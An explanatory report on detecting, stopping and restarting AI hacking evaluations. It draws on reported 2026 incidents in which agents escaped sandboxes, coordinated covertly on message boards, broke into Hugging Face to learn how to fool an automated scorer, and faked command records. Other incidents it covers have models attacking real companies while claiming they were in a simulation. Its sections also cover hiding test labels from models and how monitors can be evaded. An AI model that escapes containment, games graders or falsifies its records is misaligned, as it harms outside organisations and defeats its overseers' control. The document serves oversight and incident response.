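This only works if the model can't tamper with the records. An agent that could edit the register could add its next target to the scope, and one that obtained the laboratory's signing key could label any activity as a test. The register, the key and the gateway therefore need to be outside the sandbox, controlled by people who don't rely on the agent to manage them.

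### Hiding the label from the model

The tsunami centre can put TEST at both ends of a title because it doesn't matter if the recipients know the message is a test. In an AI evaluation, a label that the model can read adds to evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. Labels for staff and monitors should therefore sit where the model cannot read them.

The label can go in the register and the gateway's log, but not in account names, machine names, folder names or email addresses, because an agent comes across these as it works. An account called "eval-4127" would give the test away, and so would an error message such as "Connection blocked by evaluation gateway". Monitors can read the label, but their replies to the model should leave it out.

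Even a meaningless number can become a clue if it appears only in tests. If the model has to see an identifier, the laboratory can give ordinary sessions identifiers in the same form. After a run, staff can search the transcript for the run identifier to check whether it leaked.

Hiding the label from the model also hides it from outsiders. The owner of a server that receives strange traffic from the laboratory can't look in the laboratory's private register, and the model might see a public notice attached to the traffic. The laboratory can still give outside organisations a phone number to call with the time and address of a suspicious connection, so that its staff can check the register for them.

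## Why staff dismiss real alarms during a test

OpenAI's responders traced the alarm of 27 June 2026 to the right evaluation, so they had the information a test label is meant to supply. Finding the correct source seems to have made the alarm easier to dismiss.

### What OpenAI's staff saw

OpenAI's technical report dates the main events to the minute. Most of the warning signs involved Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages to agents without internet access. The agents discovered that they could use it to leave each other notes and to reach the internet.

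| Date | What staff saw | What they made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled July's incident did not know how much this mattered |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a scan of the research network | Responders traced it to the ExploitGym evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
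| 4–5 July | Artifactory failed under heavy traffic, and an intruder had taken administrator control of it | A security incident, which they answered by rebuilding the server and closing the known routes in |
| 11–13 July | Nothing, while the agents broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | The security tool detected unusual activity by Artifactory's accounts | Unexpected behaviour in ExploitGym, with no known link to Hugging Face |
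| 20 July | Hugging Face passwords and keys turned up among files the agents had stored elsewhere | OpenAI's own agents were probably responsible |

Responders already had evidence of a serious problem on 27 June, when they found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. Neither should have been possible, because the agents were supposed to be working separately in sandboxes. Agents had also taken administrator control of Artifactory the evening before, but according to OpenAI's account, responders discovered this only on 5 July.

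Staff took the July outage seriously. They took Artifactory offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. But the leaders in charge did not know about the message board, even though responders had identified it eight days earlier. In its shorter account, OpenAI concedes that the wider implications of the board and the internet access were "not yet understood". The company therefore repaired the server and restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

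On 19 July the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's sensors, and took control of a cluster of OpenAI's machines. At 17:34 an agent solved the challenge the evaluators had given it.

Staff connected these events to Hugging Face after OpenAI reported the credentials it had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in, and that the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server had appeared in its investigation.

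According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. The May observation needed to reach more people, but the June alert had reached people who could act, and they had investigated it.

### What outside investigators add

METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three researchers to OpenAI for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. The researchers had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they often found poor. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's own investigation process, so they cannot confirm what its staff knew or decided.

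A responder would have had little time. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, and some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of them stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, apparently because an outside process had shut them down, though the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, when nobody at OpenAI had yet connected the attack to the company's own agents.

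The two reports differ on the motive. OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's shorter account is closer to this. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. It didn't, so the attack gained them nothing. A responder who expected them to stop once they had the answers would have been wrong.

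OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found faked command records in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. All the examples they found were small tests, and OpenAI's monitors may read a different record. Even so, responders have another reason to check a gateway's log as well as the transcript.

### A correct explanation can end the search

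An alarm usually has one cause, so finding a cause makes the others less likely. This reasoning is sound when the causes more or less exclude each other, as a known test and an outside attacker do. It doesn't work for a known test and a test that has got out of control, because the same test can be both.

Suppose responders think an alarm has a 10% chance of coming from an outside attacker, an 88% chance of coming from a test behaving as planned, and a 2% chance of coming from a test that has escaped. They then trace the activity to one of their own evaluations. This rules out the attacker but leaves the other two possibilities in the same proportion. The chance of an escaped test rises slightly, to 2.2% (2 ÷ 90), so the responders have no reason to feel relieved about the test.

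Radiologists make a similar mistake, which they call satisfaction of search. After finding one abnormality in an image, they are less likely to find another. Berbaum and colleagues (1990), in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, added artificial nodules to chest X-rays and found that readers became worse at detecting the real abnormalities in the same images.

We can only guess whether OpenAI's on-call staff went wrong in this way, because the company's report includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*). The staff may instead have known about the risk and thought it small, or lacked an easy way to stop the run.

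On 11 September 2001, US air-defence staff could have dismissed a call about a hijacked airliner as part of an exercise, but they didn't. *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) records that the call came at about 8:38 a.m., that the staff asked whether it was "real-world or exercise", and that the caller said it was neither an exercise nor a test.

The staff had good reason to ask, because the exercise that day included a simulated hijacking. *9/11 Live* (Bronner, 2006) reports that the officer in charge of the operations floor at first thought somebody had started it early. The commander of NORAD later estimated that switching to the real event took about 30 seconds. The Commission concluded that the exercise had, if anything, sped up the response, because more staff than usual were on duty. The sector had about nine minutes' notice before the aircraft hit the World Trade Center.

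"Real-world or exercise?" was the right question to ask about the hijacking because it could not be both, and the caller, who was outside the exercise, knew which it was. At OpenAI on 27 June, the truthful answer to the same question would have been "exercise", even though the responders had already found agents reaching things they weren't supposed to reach.

### False alarms and rare targets

People who hear many false alarms tend to answer fewer alarms. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people a task to work on while alarms sounded, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were genuine. About nine in ten participants answered roughly the proportion of alarms they expected to be real. The others mostly answered all or none.

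If responders did the same with alarms that are real 4% of the time, they would answer about one in 25. Unless they could tell which alarms were real, they would miss nearly all the real ones. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment didn't test alarms that unreliable.

False alarms don't always lead staff to dismiss real ones. Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined 495 warnings that two aircraft might pass too close together, issued at five US control centres, and judged 45% of them false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings ignored more warnings overall, but there was no sign that they ignored more of the real ones or responded to them more slowly. The controllers could see the aircraft on their screens and had often acted before the warning came. This suggests that a laboratory can tolerate more false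 alarms if its responders have a quick, independent way to check them, such as a gateway log.

A second line of research is about how well people find things that are rarely there. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They gave up on each image sooner when tools were rare.

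Some of those misses may have come from pressing the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people caught many of their errors if they could change their last answer. But Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, saw the same pattern among radiologists, who are unlikely to be making that mistake. The researchers mixed 100 breast-screening cases, half of them with cancer, into a clinic's ordinary work over nine months, keeping cancer below 1% of all cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same cases in a session where half the patients had cancer.

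Rarity seems more likely than false alarms to have influenced OpenAI's staff in June. They investigated the alert, which people worn down by false alarms might not have done. OpenAI describes the July attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, so nobody on call could have seen one before. Past experience was also becoming a worse guide. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that models are now so capable "in so many dimensions" that people can lose track of any one of them (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

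Screeners rarely see real weapons, so airports insert images of fake ones into the X-rays they inspect. A laboratory could similarly plant records of an escaped test among its alerts, but this would give staff another reason to think that the next real alert was part of a test. A laboratory that does this should require a full response to every alert and tell staff only afterwards that one was planted.

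### Why "probably part of the test" is not a reason to continue

Letting a test continue can be a mistake even when the responder correctly judges that an alarm is probably harmless. The example below uses invented numbers to show how.

Suppose 1 alert in 500 is real, and an alert shows a warning sign, such as traffic to an unknown address, that is 20 times as likely when the emergency is real as when it is not. Without the sign, the odds that the alert is real are 1 to 499. Multiplying by 20 gives odds of 20 to 499, or a probability of about 4% (20 ÷ 519).

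Suppose a needless stop causes a loss of 10 units and a missed incident causes a loss of 1,000. By the stopping rule given earlier, the threshold is 10 ÷ 1,010, or about 1%. The alert's probability of being real is about 4%, well above that threshold. Continuing has an expected loss of about 39 units (1,000 times the unrounded probability), while stopping has an expected loss of just under 10. The responder should therefore stop the test, even though there is a 96% chance that nothing is wrong.

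The probability also depends on what the responder has heard from colleagues. Suppose the June responders had known about the unauthorised internet access in May, and that such a report is five times more likely when a test is out of control. If the two signs were independent, the chance would rise from 4% to about 17%. Both signs involved Artifactory, so they would overlap somewhat and the true figure would be lower.

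### Would this make testing impossible?

Evaluators could reasonably object that they'd never finish a test if they stopped for every 4% chance of a real emergency. Hacking evaluations set off alerts all the time and can run for days. Whether the evaluators are right depends on how many alerts have the warning sign and how much each stop would disrupt the test.

Suppose 20 of 10,000 alerts are real, and the warning sign appears in 8 of the real ones and about 200 of the harmless ones. Then about 4% of the alerts with the sign are real, which matches the figure above.

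| Policy | Incidents missed | Needless stops | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 20 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Stop when the warning sign appears | 12 | 200 | 14,000 |
| Stop for every alert | 0 | 9,980 | 99,800 |
| Pause for every alert, at a cost of 1 each | 0 | 9,980 | 9,980 |

The objectors are right about stopping for every alert, which costs five times as much as never stopping. Under the rule, though, staff would stop for only about 2% of alerts, because an ordinary alert has a 0.2% chance of being real, which is below the 1% threshold. They would still miss 12 of the 20 incidents, so they would need other warning signs as well.

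The threshold rises with the loss from a needless stop. If that loss is 100 units, because stopping throws away days of computing, staff should stop only for alerts above about 9% and let the 4% alert go. Stopping for the 4% alert breaks even at a loss of about 40 units. If a needless pause loses only 1 unit, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and every alert is worth pausing for.

Making pauses less disruptive is therefore a better answer to the objection than tolerating more risk. Staff could cut one run's outside connection while the agent keeps working inside the sandbox, or save a machine's state and freeze it so the run can resume from the same point. They could also hold back new runs while they investigate an existing one. OpenAI is building tools to halt evaluations by type of agent or task, and now expects staff to pause if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

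Such a pause also limits the damage the agents can do while staff investigate. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders investigated for hours before they began stopping runs, and during that time the agents did some of their worst damage to the company's own systems.

A partial pause may not prevent all the harm, because an agent that has already copied passwords or left a program running on someone else's server can still do harm after its connection is cut. If the pause prevented only four-fifths of the harm in each real incident, the total in the last row of the table would rise to about 14,000, which is no better than fully stopping when the warning sign appears.

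The sums also assume that the decision-maker counts everyone's losses. A needless stop delays the laboratory's own work, whereas much of the harm from a missed incident falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face. If staff counted only a tenth of that harm, their threshold would rise from 1% to 9%, and they would dismiss the 4% alert.

Release dates can have the same effect by making each delay seem worse. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two OpenAI employees emailed executives months before the incident to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. There is no evidence that this reply influenced the on-call staff in June, but such a message would make somebody reluctant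 to stop a run.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that official inquiries should examine management's decisions as well as the models' behaviour. Those decisions include the weight given to each possible harm in this calculation. Managers can set these weights before a test begins, including the weight for harm to outsiders, so that the person on call doesn't have to weigh a delayed release against damage to a stranger's servers.

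## Declaring a real incident, stopping the test and restarting it

Before a test, managers can settle more than how much weight to give a stranger's losses. They can also write down which events count as an emergency, who responds and how fast, which leaves the person on call with few decisions to make at two in the morning. Such a procedure has seven parts, in this order:

1. The trigger. The plan lists events that start the procedure, such as a connection to an address outside the scope of the test.
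2. The declaration. Someone declares a real incident, using the agreed signal.
3. The limit on doubt. If nobody can show within a set number of minutes that the event is harmless, staff treat it as real.
4. The stop. Staff halt the run that set off the alarm, along with any others that may have the same problem.
5. The evidence. They save the records and the machines before anybody repairs anything.
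6. The notices. They tell their managers, the model's developer and the people affected.
7. The restart. Named people decide when testing may resume, and on what conditions.

### The AISI incident of 28 July 2026

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare a new cyber range, a simulated network built for hacking tests, with an existing one.

The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert about Tor traffic. Once they found the malicious code, AISI declared a security incident and stopped all related evaluations. Within an hour of the alert it had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. Later that day it cut off all users' access to the models under test and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

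Staff then reviewed all 122 runs, scanning the transcripts with software and having experts read the suspicious ones. The transcripts held 212,840 messages, according to *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a blog post by the company Chaos Labs. AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

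The response was quick, but it came three days after the first out-of-scope action. The last run ended an hour after the alert, so a faster response could have shortened the incident by at most an hour. A monitor that caught the first out-of-scope action would have shortened it by days. AISI names its reliance on general security monitoring as a weakness and plans to add a monitor that watches each evaluation as it runs.

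Even that alert was partly luck. The agent used Tor to get around GitHub restrictions, and without those restrictions its traffic might have looked ordinary. According to a timeline that Willison (2026) reproduced from AISI's technical report, the run lasted about 34.5 hours, and the public warning about the malware came out during that time. AISI still learned of the attack from the network alert.

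### Triggers, and who may act on them

A trigger for declaring a real incident should describe something people can observe, because they can argue for hours about what kind of event it is. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a wiki to use as a message board, and that the company did not disclose this for weeks. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI handled the Hugging Face break-in as a conventional security incident but regarded the wiki activity as another instance of misalignment it had already documented. In both cases, agents had used somebody else's website without authorisation, so a trigger worded that way would have covered both without anyone having to choose a category first.

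OpenAI is now drawing up triggers graded by severity, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between separate runs. For a hacking evaluation, a laboratory might use these:

- A run connects to an address outside its scope.
- An agent opens an account or logs in to a service outside the simulated network.
- Agents in separate runs exchange messages.
- Somebody outside the laboratory complains.
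- A monitor or log stops reporting.

Agents in hacking evaluations routinely probe their surroundings, so a trigger for "probing" would go off constantly. A trigger based on network addresses takes less judgement to apply, because an address is either on the list or it isn't. But no list will cover everything, so anyone should be able to stop a run without citing a trigger.

Some laboratories may prefer a committee to decide, so that tests aren't stopped needlessly. Suppose three people are watching a test and judging independently. Each has an 80% chance of recognising a real emergency and a 5% chance of mistaking a harmless event for one.

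| Who has to agree | Chance of stopping a real emergency | Chance of stopping for a harmless event |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of them | 99.2% | 14.3% |
| Two of the three | 89.6% | 0.7% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.01% |

A committee also takes time to assemble. If a needless stop does little harm, one person's judgement should be enough to stop a test.

Restarting a test differs from stopping it because the more harmful mistake is to act too soon. If three people must all approve the restart, and each has an 80% chance of spotting a fault, the chance that all three miss it is only 0.8%. That figure assumes they miss faults independently, so they need different sources of information. For example, three managers who had read the same account of OpenAI's July outage would all have missed the message board.

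Dismissing an alert also needs care. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated flags on the company's training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. At a minimum, whoever closes an alert should write down the evidence for closing it.

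### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI limited how long staff can take to decide whether an alert is real, as *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word, and they pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

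The person who wants to continue has to prove that continuing is safe. The monitoring covers all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

A 30-minute limit would have required a pause by 12:33 UTC on 19 July, about two hours before the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets and five hours before responders began stopping runs.

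The rule might have changed nothing on 27 June, because responders who had traced the activity to an evaluation could have called the alert false. The rule would be stronger if staff had to show that the activity stayed within scope.

An agent can also do a lot in thirty minutes. On 11 July, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents uploaded a file to Hugging Face at 04:35 and had posted some of Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board by 05:04. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors picking up a concern, so the pause could come an hour after the monitors pick it up. OpenAI believes its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in, which would have left plenty of time. When an alert comes later than that, staff should cut the run's outside connection before investigating.

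### Stopping without waiting for a person

The 30-minute rule depends on somebody answering the page, so in August OpenAI was building software to end an evaluation if nobody responded within "a short period of time". A second person on call helps, but less if both people miss pages for the same reason, such as a fault in the paging system. If each misses one night-time page in ten, both will miss one in a hundred when their misses are independent, but closer to one in ten when the misses share a cause.

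Anthropic uses a live monitor to check whether a model is probing its test environment aggressively, trying to escape or unexpectedly getting internet access. If so, the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a human. Anthropic also asks outside organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced safeguards to use a monitor that is given the scope of the test and ends any run that goes beyond it.

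| | AISI on 28 July | OpenAI's rule | Anthropic's live monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | Unusual network traffic | A likely breach of a critical security boundary | Aggressive probing, an escape attempt or unexpected internet access |
| Who stops the run | Staff | Staff, with an automatic stop planned | Software |
| How quickly | Within an hour of the alert | Within 30 minutes of the page, unless staff can show that the alert is false | Before the flagged action runs |
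| What stops | Every run in the evaluation | The activity that caused the alert | The flagged action and its task |

Automatic stops can distort an evaluation's results. Mythos 5 acted outside the scope in nine of its 43 runs at AISI. If a monitor had stopped those nine runs and the evaluators had scored them as failures, Mythos 5 could have looked less capable than it was. Evaluators should report stopped runs separately. In training, the model may also learn to avoid the monitor. Anthropic modified the version of the monitor it uses in training so as not to reward this.

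An automatic stop may also come too late or fail to take effect. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers who build their own agents, explains that OpenAI's monitor reviews actions while the agent keeps working, so an action may have finished before the monitor flags it. Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has already done, and a recorded block doesn't confirm that the agent stopped. OpenAI tells customers not to retry the blocked work automatically, to keep the records and to have a person review any changes. The advice about retries is relevant to laboratories because evaluation software often restarts a run that has ended unexpectedly.

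### How much to stop, and what to save

When a run causes an alarm, a sensible default is to stop every run that shares a model, an account or a route to the internet with it, and then resume those that prove unaffected. Stopping only the run that caused the alarm would not have been enough at AISI. According to Chaos Labs, a Mythos 5 agent there had left an access token (a kind of password) in public view, and a GPT-5.6 Sol agent in another run found and used it. Even stopping every Mythos 5 run would have left the second agent running.

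Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company stopped all its hacking evaluations before it had identified any incidents. It began reviewing old transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. It stopped the evaluations that day, when it had found only transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It identified the three incidents the next day.

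A wide stop is hard to carry out completely. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the break-in. On 29 July they found another version from the same family still handling a small amount of traffic. A register of current runs makes it easier to find runs that were missed.

Staff then have to choose between ending the run and freezing it. Ending it is simpler and removes any chance that the agent resumes, but shutting down the machine erases its memory, including running programs and any passwords they held. Freezing the machine preserves that memory, so investigators can examine what the agent was doing when it stopped.

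Freezing has drawbacks too. Somebody may resume the machine by mistake, and the agent may notice afterwards that the clock has jumped, which could make it suspect a test. Staff can get most of the benefit by working in this order:

1. Cut the outside connection and freeze the machine together. An agent that is still running after it loses its connection may look for another.
2. Copy the machine's memory and disk to storage that no agent can reach.
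3. Save the transcript, the prompt, the settings and the gateway's log.
4. List every account the agent opened and every password or key it could have read, and cancel them.
5. End the run.

Responders should also record what they decided, when and why. Without this record, nobody can later tell whether a bad decision came from missing information or from misjudging the information available.

The people who tell managers about an incident should also ask them whether anyone has seen something like it before. At OpenAI, somebody could have said yes. AISI also had to notify GitHub and others outside, but a laboratory can ask its own teams within the first hour.

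### OpenAI's restart in July

After the outage, OpenAI kept a copy of the Artifactory server's storage and brought a rebuilt server online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. That afternoon, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 on 8 July agents were on the internet again.

OpenAI's repairs successfully blocked the route agents had used to take control of the server and removed the shared password. The rebuild also wiped the message board, as a side effect. But the agents found a different weakness in the same server, and by the afternoon of 8 July they had a new board that put messages in folder names. OpenAI notes that the model's training had overlapped with the period when it could use the old board and reach the internet. The model had already learned to look for ways around the server by the time OpenAI replaced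 it.

Three failed attempts to get out were weak evidence that the repair had worked. Even if each attempt had a 50% chance of succeeding, all three would fail one time in eight. The agents that resumed work on 7 July could make far more attempts, and more varied ones.

On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the server anyone could read, and used it to regain administrator control. Cleanup after an incident therefore has to cover anything the agents left for one another, as well as the weakness they used.

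### Searching earlier runs

Once a laboratory knows that a test has reached the outside world, it should check whether other tests did so unnoticed. It can't assume that outsiders would have complained. When Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had attacked, neither of the two it could reach had detected anything.

Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, from January, because the AI agent running it overlooked a set of transcripts in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. The mistake was in choosing what to search, so reading the selected transcripts more carefully would not have corrected it. If a search covers 90% of the relevant runs and finds 90% of the incidents in them, it will find only 81% of all the incidents.

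Anthropic's wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others. This is reassuring, but a search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four one time in 16. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like, which may have made them easier to find. A laboratory could test its search more rigorously by planting several kinds of invented incidents in the records without telling the people who design the search.

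The search can continue after testing resumes if the new runs are properly isolated. By 31 August, Anthropic's internal hacking evaluations were running again. If the search reveals a new way out, the laboratory should stop testing again.

### Conditions for restarting

The 2026 incidents suggest these conditions:

- The team can explain how the agents got out, and has asked other teams what they know. OpenAI met neither part of this condition on 7 July.
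- Somebody has looked for other ways out. Anthropic asks its partners to have the model itself try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. The model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Staff have cancelled every exposed password and key, and removed any files and accounts that the agents left.
- A live monitor can stop a run, and staff have recently tested that it does.
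- Every task has a solution within its scope. A faulty prompt had led some of AISI's agents to conclude that theirs did not.
- Testing resumes in stages. After 20 July, OpenAI at first blocked all outside connections from its research sandboxes, and then considered each kind of work separately.
- The people who approve the restart include someone from outside the team that needs the results.

Trial runs can show whether a common fault has gone. Mythos 5 acted outside the scope in about 21% of its runs at AISI. If that rate hadn't changed, 13 clean runs in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so they would be fairly good evidence of improvement.

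This method is impractical for rare faults. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs in its first search, and ruling out a fault at that rate with the same confidence would take about 70,000 clean runs. A laboratory will rarely have time for that many, so it has to rely on isolation and live monitoring to protect against such faults.

### A one-page plan for an overnight evaluation

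Suppose the laboratory that registered run R-4127 wants to leave it running from 20:00 to 08:00, alongside other runs of the same evaluation. Its plan might look like this.

Roles:

- The night responder is awake and answers alerts.
- The evaluation lead is on call and knows the design of the test.
- The security lead is on call and can stop any run in the laboratory.
- The restart approvers are the security lead and a manager from another team.

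Anyone may say "stop the run" or "real incident" without asking permission. Only the evaluation lead may say "test over", which means that staff may delete the sandbox.

| Minutes after a trigger | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Software | Cuts the run's outside connection, freezes its machines, and pages the night responder and the evaluation lead |
| 5 | Night responder | Acknowledges the page. If nobody has, software freezes every run in the evaluation and pages the security lead |
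| 15 | Night responder | Closes the alert if the gateway's log shows that everything stayed within scope, and writes down why. Otherwise declares a real incident |
| 20 | Night responder | Has stopped every run that shares a model, an account or an internet route with this one |
| 30 | Security lead | Confirms at the gateway that all traffic has ended, and cancels exposed passwords and keys |
| 45 | Evaluation lead | Has copied the frozen machines, transcripts and logs to separate storage |
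| 60 | Security lead | Has told management and the model's developer, asked other teams what they have seen, and begun contacting anyone affected |
| Next working day, at the earliest | Restart approvers | Check the conditions for restarting, and both sign |

If the night responder is still unsure what to do at minute 15, the plan requires her to declare a real incident. As a compromise, other runs may stay connected until minute 20. A laboratory that tests very capable models, or allows any internet access, should freeze all other runs at minute 0.

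Each false alarm delays the run by up to 15 minutes, so four in a night would use up at most one of the twelve hours. If there are many more than that, the laboratory should make its triggers more precise or put more people on duty rather than extend the time limit, which would leave a real incident running for longer.

### Rehearsing the plan

The laboratory can rehearse with a small program, written by staff, that tries to connect from the sandbox to a server the laboratory owns but has left out of the scope. This sets off a genuine alert without involving the model or any outsider. The organisers then compare the times in the logs. These are invented:

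| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| The program attempts the connection | 02:14:00 |
| The alert reaches the night responder | 02:15:10 |
| She acknowledges it | 02:19:30 |
| She orders the other runs to stop | 02:31:00 |
| The gateway logs the last outside traffic from any of them | 02:38:00 |

The time to stop, measured from the first event to the last, is 24 minutes, four more than the plan allows. If the organisers had measured only from her acknowledgement to her order, they would have got eleven and a half minutes and thought the stop was within the limit. The seven minutes after the order need investigating, since some program evidently kept running after she told it to stop.

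One rehearsal tests only one set of circumstances, so the organisers should hold others at different hours, with the night responder not answering, with a monitor switched off, and with somebody trying to restart a run without approval. They should judge the plan by its slowest result, because averaging the results can obscure a night when nobody answered the phone.

Rehearsals should be unannounced, like planted alerts, but the security lead must know about them so that nobody warns another company or the police about an invented incident. The responder, who believes the alert, will probably announce a "real incident" at minute 15, so the organisers need a different phrase, such as "no play", for an emergency that arises during the rehearsal.

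## Why a model under test may treat real events as simulated

In the overnight plan, staff learn from the gateway's log that a run has left its scope. The model often has evidence of this earlier, because it reads every reply from the systems it contacts. In the four Anthropic incidents, the models had such evidence and kept attacking, in some cases for hours.

### The four incidents

All four incidents happened in hacking evaluations built by Irregular, an outside partner. In each one, the model had internet access, contrary to its prompt.

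Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company. It set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software, and spent most of the run trying to get an account there, at one point looking for money to pay for a phone number. Fifteen real systems installed the package. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked credentials that the model used to enter that company's live database.

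Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target without finding the flag. It then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account. Three other runs of the same evaluation attacked the same company.

An internal research model, probably about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. While looking for the target, it reached the internet and concluded that it was a replica. It then attacked neighbouring systems, which it took for other contestants' targets, and got into one. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company.

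The fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that had accidentally made its target unreachable. The model tried to end the task, but a fault in the evaluation software stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it took over a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

### Anthropic's first account and its second

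In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the model during a test). The models had written that they were in a simulation. Anthropic thought they believed this, and that the belief was arguably reasonable given the prompt.

Anthropic withdrew that account in September and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased, and that they read the evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on. It also calls them reckless, meaning that they kept trying to solve the task even when this could do harm.

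The July account had also described it as somewhat reassuring that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped without prompting. To test how reliably it would do so, Anthropic used resampling, re-running the model from the point in the transcript where it recognised the real company. The model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

How bad that is depends on whether each stretch of ten actions is an independent chance to stop. If it is, the model would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and an 82% chance within 300. If a model that carries on once is likely to carry on again, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

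### How the models misread the evidence

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether each came from a real system or a simulated one. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three of its actions, about 1%. In 72% it described the output as part of the simulation, and in the other 27% it did not address whether the output was real.

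Part of that gap has an innocent explanation. The copies had to answer a direct question, while the model in the run was free to ignore it. The copies also lacked the rest of the context, including the statement that the model had no internet access. That statement was a good reason to doubt any single realistic output.

Suppose the prompt makes a model 99% sure that everything it meets is simulated. It then sees an output that is three times more likely to come from a real system than from a simulated one. The odds of a simulation fall from 99:1 to 99:3, so the model should still be 97% sure. After five such outputs, the odds are 99:243, and it should think the world is probably real. This calculation treats the outputs as independent evidence, which they aren't entirely, because a careful simulation would get many details right at once. Even so, the model should become less sure of the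 simulation as realistic details accumulate.

Mythos 5 went the other way. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed itself to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, and it was close to zero when the package went out, around action 1,400. It later recovered to about 30%, after the software had compacted the transcript for the second time. (Compaction replaces a long transcript with a summary so that the model can keep working.)

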